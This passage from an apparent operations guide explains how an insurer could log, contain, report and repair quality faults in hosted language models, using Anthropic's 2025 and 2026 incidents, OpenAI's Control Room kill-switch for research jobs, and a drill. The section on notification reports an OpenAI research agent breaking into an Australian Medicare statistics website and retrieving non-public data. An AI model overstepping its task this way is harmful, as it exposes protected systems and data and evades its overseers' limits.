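Misrouting rates also differed by cloud, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. The 16% presumably describes Anthropic's own API, because Anthropic reports the clouds separately. If the insurer had sent 500,000 Sonnet 4 requests a day at an even rate, about 3,300 would have been misrouted in the worst hour on Anthropic's API, compared with 900 in a full day at Bedrock's peak rate and no more than two in a day on Google Cloud. The other two faults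 didn't affect the clouds. An insurer that logged only the model name, "Sonnet 4", couldn't have told which of these cases applied to it.

### Why the tests missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then tries the change on a small group. These evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly, Anthropic says, because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

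A benchmark could have revealed little in early August, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80% of them right. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers and the model fails all of those, its score falls by 0.64 points, but chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points. If 16% went to the wrong servers, the score could fall by 12.8 points. That drop would be easy to notice, but it would appear only if the test requests were routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch faults of this kind.

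Outside engineers disagreed about the main lesson. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wonders whether serving a model on three kinds of chip is worth the trouble. Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known answer. Hearn has a point about the third fault, because a unit test can check whether a function returns the most likely token. But the test would have had to cover the right batch sizes, and it would not have caught the misrouting, where each piece of software may have worked as designed.

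Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the work further by limiting when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits matter more for some of the three faults than for others. Engineers can count misrouted requests using only a record of which server handled each one. To find stray Thai characters, they need to read the text or have a program scan it without showing it to anybody. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its release process, and the insurer could easily run a similar scan on its own letters.

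The insurer can also help the provider's engineers, who may not be able to see its claims. If its clients agree in advance, it can send a few bad letters with their request IDs on the day it notices a problem. Anthropic says users' examples and reports of specific changes helped it isolate the 2025 faults.

### Share of requests and share of users

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, even though the fault began at 0.8% of requests, because people send many messages. The formula for repeated attempts to get past a classifier applies here too. If each message independently has a 0.8% chance of going wrong, a user who sends 45 messages has a chance of 1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30 of meeting the fault at least once. At the peak rate of 16%, sending ten messages in an hour would have given a user an 83% chance.

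The match with Anthropic's 30% is partly luck. Anthropic hasn't published how many messages the average user sent, and the rate changed during the month. The messages also weren't independent because the routing was sticky, as with fallbacks, so follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to reach the same wrong server.

Stickiness concentrates the harm. Suppose 1,000 users send 45 messages each, and 0.8% of the 45,000 messages, or 360, go to the wrong servers:

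| How messages go wrong | Users affected | Bad messages per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Each one independently | About 303 | 1.2 |
| In whole conversations of nine messages | About 39 | 9 |
| All of a user's messages together | 8 | 45 |

A dashboard would show 0.8% for every row. In the first row, nearly a third of the users get one odd answer, and most of them probably ignore it. In the last row, eight people find the product unusable, and their colleagues can't reproduce the problem. Stickiness means a given error rate affects fewer users, so much of the 30% probably comes from the days after 29 August.

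The insurer should therefore add a conversation ID to its call log and count affected requests, conversations, clerks and firms separately. It also shouldn't assume that the 39 firms that didn't complain had no problem, since the other firm may have complained only because its bad answers came close together.

### The Claude Code faults of 2026

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained again. This time the requests reached the right model and Anthropic's API was working normally. In Willison (2026)'s summary, the models weren't to blame, and the faults were in the software around them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

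| Change | In effect | Models | Where a log could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The effort value sent with each request |
| Older reasoning deleted again and again after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The request headers, and the count of cached tokens |
| New instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | The exact system prompt |

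Anthropic made the first change on purpose, because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. It told users about the change in the program, but most kept the new default. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Instead, the program deleted it on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less memory of its reasons. Each deletion also changed the opening text, so the servers couldn't reuse their cached results. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A call log with cached-token counts might therefore have revealed the bug, even if it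 stored no text from the conversations.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from the people looking for it, and finding the cause took more than a week. One of those experiments ran only inside Anthropic, so its engineers and its customers had different configurations of the same product.

The third change limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic had tested this change for weeks without seeing a problem. During the investigation, Anthropic removed the system prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus models.

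Someone who logged only the model name would have seen "claude-opus-4-6" throughout March and had no reason to suspect a problem. Like Claude Code, the insurer's assistant has its own system prompt, default settings and rules for shortening long conversations, and these can go wrong in the same way. If a bug dropped the policy terms from the prompt after an idle hour, valuations might fall even though the model hadn't changed.

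The insurer's log therefore has to record the configuration the gateway sent, not just a version number copied from a release plan. The gateway should hash the final system prompt and save the actual effort level, such as "medium", rather than "default". It should also record which experiments were active for that clerk and which parts of the conversation the application had removed. With these fields, an investigator can compare valuations before and after each change and see which change came first.

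Anthropic confirmed the causes on 23 April, about seven weeks after the first change. Fortune (2026) reported that several customers said they had cancelled subscriptions by then and that some felt "gaslit". LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident and that a detailed explanation weeks later does not replace it.

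Customers who kept their own records were better able to investigate. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms closely fit the three causes. The same article relays complaints that Claude Code hands tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than users expect, which only detailed logs reveal. Without a person who might notice a worse answer, an automated process can pass it on through several more steps.

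### Containing the fault

Once the insurer knows which route, model or configuration is at fault, it can usually move the traffic somewhere else. In August 2025, switching Sonnet 4 from Anthropic's API to Google Cloud would have avoided almost all the misrouting. The log of current routes helps the insurer find an alternative that is free of the fault and meets each client's rules on location. If none exists, the insurer has to stop the assistant for the firms concerned.

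OpenAI has built a fast stop for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs, such as training runs, tests and data processing, and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring system, which checks the model's reasoning and actions, sends the ID of a suspicious job to Control Room.
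2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
3. When the job next asks a model for output, the inference software checks whether it still has permission.
4. The software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until Control Room is working again.

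The 35-second stop doesn't apply to customers' requests. The models that OpenAI sells run on separate, more centralised systems with their own arrangements for taking a model offline. OpenAI writes that Control Room connects every research inference workload, but 凤凰网 reports that it covers all research on frontier models and is still being extended to other research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) likewise describes the 35-second stop as a research measure.

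The insurer could use this design for its gateway's block list, so that it can block a single task, a clerk or a firm. With a 35-second delay, about 400 more requests would get through across all firms, an average of ten per firm. If the gateway also refuses every request when the block list is unavailable, the list needs a backup, as the log does.

### Notifying people in time

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

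| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a review covering billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
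| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its website | 88 |

Part of the delay before 12 August is understandable, since OpenAI had to find one incident among billions of runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had already documented the breach. It then emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the message waited there for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

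The email itself was fairly good. OpenAI described how the model got in and which files it read, said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly".

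The insurer should keep a named security contact for each client firm, ask for a reply, and telephone if none comes within a few hours. Legal deadlines may require a first report before the insurer finishes investigating, so the report can list what is still unknown. The report should also include enough detail for the client to search its own records. OpenAI's write-up of an outage in July 2025 is a good example. It includes a 55-minute window, the model name "gpt-4.1-mini" and how long the model's success rate was down, so a customer could find the failed calls in minutes.

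Faults in quality are harder to report because the calls succeed. Anthropic gave dates, models and percentages for its 2025 faults, but its public report gives customers no way to look up a particular request. Anthropic reversed the change behind the third fault on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, but it never reproduced the fault on that model, so nobody could tell a Sonnet 4 customer whether the fault had affected them. For the same reason, the insurer's notices should include a category for claims that a fault may have affected.

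### Repairing the fault and checking the repair

Undoing the last change is usually the quickest repair, if the log shows what that change was. Anthropic's experience with the workaround suggests also logging the problem each workaround prevents, along with a test for that problem. A developer who wants to remove a workaround a year later can then run the test first.

The insurer then has to redo the work that the fault damaged. Correcting the route doesn't correct a letter that undervalued a door.

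Verification has to cover every route, because a fix can reach different routes at different times. When Anthropic published its account of the 2025 faults, the routing fix was complete on its own platforms and on Google Cloud but still being rolled out to Bedrock. A Bedrock customer who closed the case after reading that the problem was "resolved" would have closed it too early. Customers may also doubt that a provider has undone a change. InfoQ mentions a single Reddit user's report that the instructions about short answers were still in Claude Code's system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The insurer can avoid the same doubt about its own assistant by comparing the hash of the outgoing prompt with the hash from before the change.

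The best check of a repair is a test that failed during the fault and passes now. If nobody saved such a test, good benchmark scores after the repair are weak evidence, because the scores also looked fine during the fault.

### A drill: one faulty region

The insurer should practise all this before it needs to. A drill in November might start with an invented notice from AWS. In this scenario, 5% of the calls to one Claude model in Stockholm went to wrongly configured servers for 12 hours on 24 September. The servers shrank photographs so much that the model missed small dents. All the calls succeeded, and each response contained the correct model name.

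The insurer first suspends deletion for that week and copies the CloudTrail records, which have about a month left. Then it searches:

| Filter | Record | Attempts left | Client firms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model through Frankfurt, in the 12 hours | Gateway's call log | 120,000 | 20 |
| Model ran in Stockholm | CloudTrail's "inferenceRegion", matched by request ID | 12,000 | 20 |
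| Request contained a photograph | Image hash in the call log | 3,000 | 19 |
| Answer led to a valuation that a client received | Claims system | 2,600 | 18 |

The gateway records only that it called Frankfurt, so without the second filter, which relies on CloudTrail, the insurer would have to treat ten times as many calls as suspect.

About 130 of the 2,600 valuations (5%) are probably wrong, but neither log shows which ones. The insurer should send AWS the 2,600 request IDs and ask which went to the faulty servers. AWS may not keep that information or may take weeks to answer, so the drill should assume AWS sends no list.

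The car-hire firm has 140 of these valuations and can expect about seven of them to be bad. A landlord with ten valuations has a 40% chance of at least one bad one if the errors are independent, and a lower chance if the routing was sticky. The insurer can't rule out any of the 18 firms, so it should write to all of them, listing each firm's claims. It can tell the two firms that dropped out of the search that their valuations didn't pass through Stockholm during the fault.

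**If the insurer kept the content**, it can rerun the 2,600 photographs on a healthy server with the original prompts. Some valuations will change by chance, so the insurer also reruns a comparison group of similar claims that ran in Frankfurt that day. Suppose 4% of the comparison group change by more than €200. If every bad valuation also changes by more than €200, about 229 of the 2,600 will change by that much, about 99 of them only by chance. The insurer can't tell which changes are due to the fault, but a human assessor can look at 229 photographs in a few days.

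**If the insurer kept only the call log**, it knows the firm, clerk, time, model and region for each valuation. Token counts might narrow the list, because many models use fewer tokens for a smaller picture, but only if AWS counted the tokens after shrinking the picture. The insurer can't rerun the valuations or read what the model wrote about each door. By November, the providers have also deleted their 30-day copies.

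Some of the lost material may exist elsewhere. The car-hire firm probably has its photographs and the letters it received. If the insurer puts one of those photographs through the same version of its gateway and the resulting hash matches the one in the log, it has recovered the exact image it sent. The prompt is harder to recover because it included text that the assistant retrieved from the policy and the claim that day. The insurer can try to rebuild it from the saved configuration version and the claims system. A matching hash would prove that the rebuilt prompt was exact, but if the hashes differ, the insurer can't tell how much of the prompt is wrong.

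If nobody kept the photograph, the call log can't replace it, and by November the garage has probably repaired the door. The insurer would then have to offer the client a settlement without knowing whether the original valuation was wrong.
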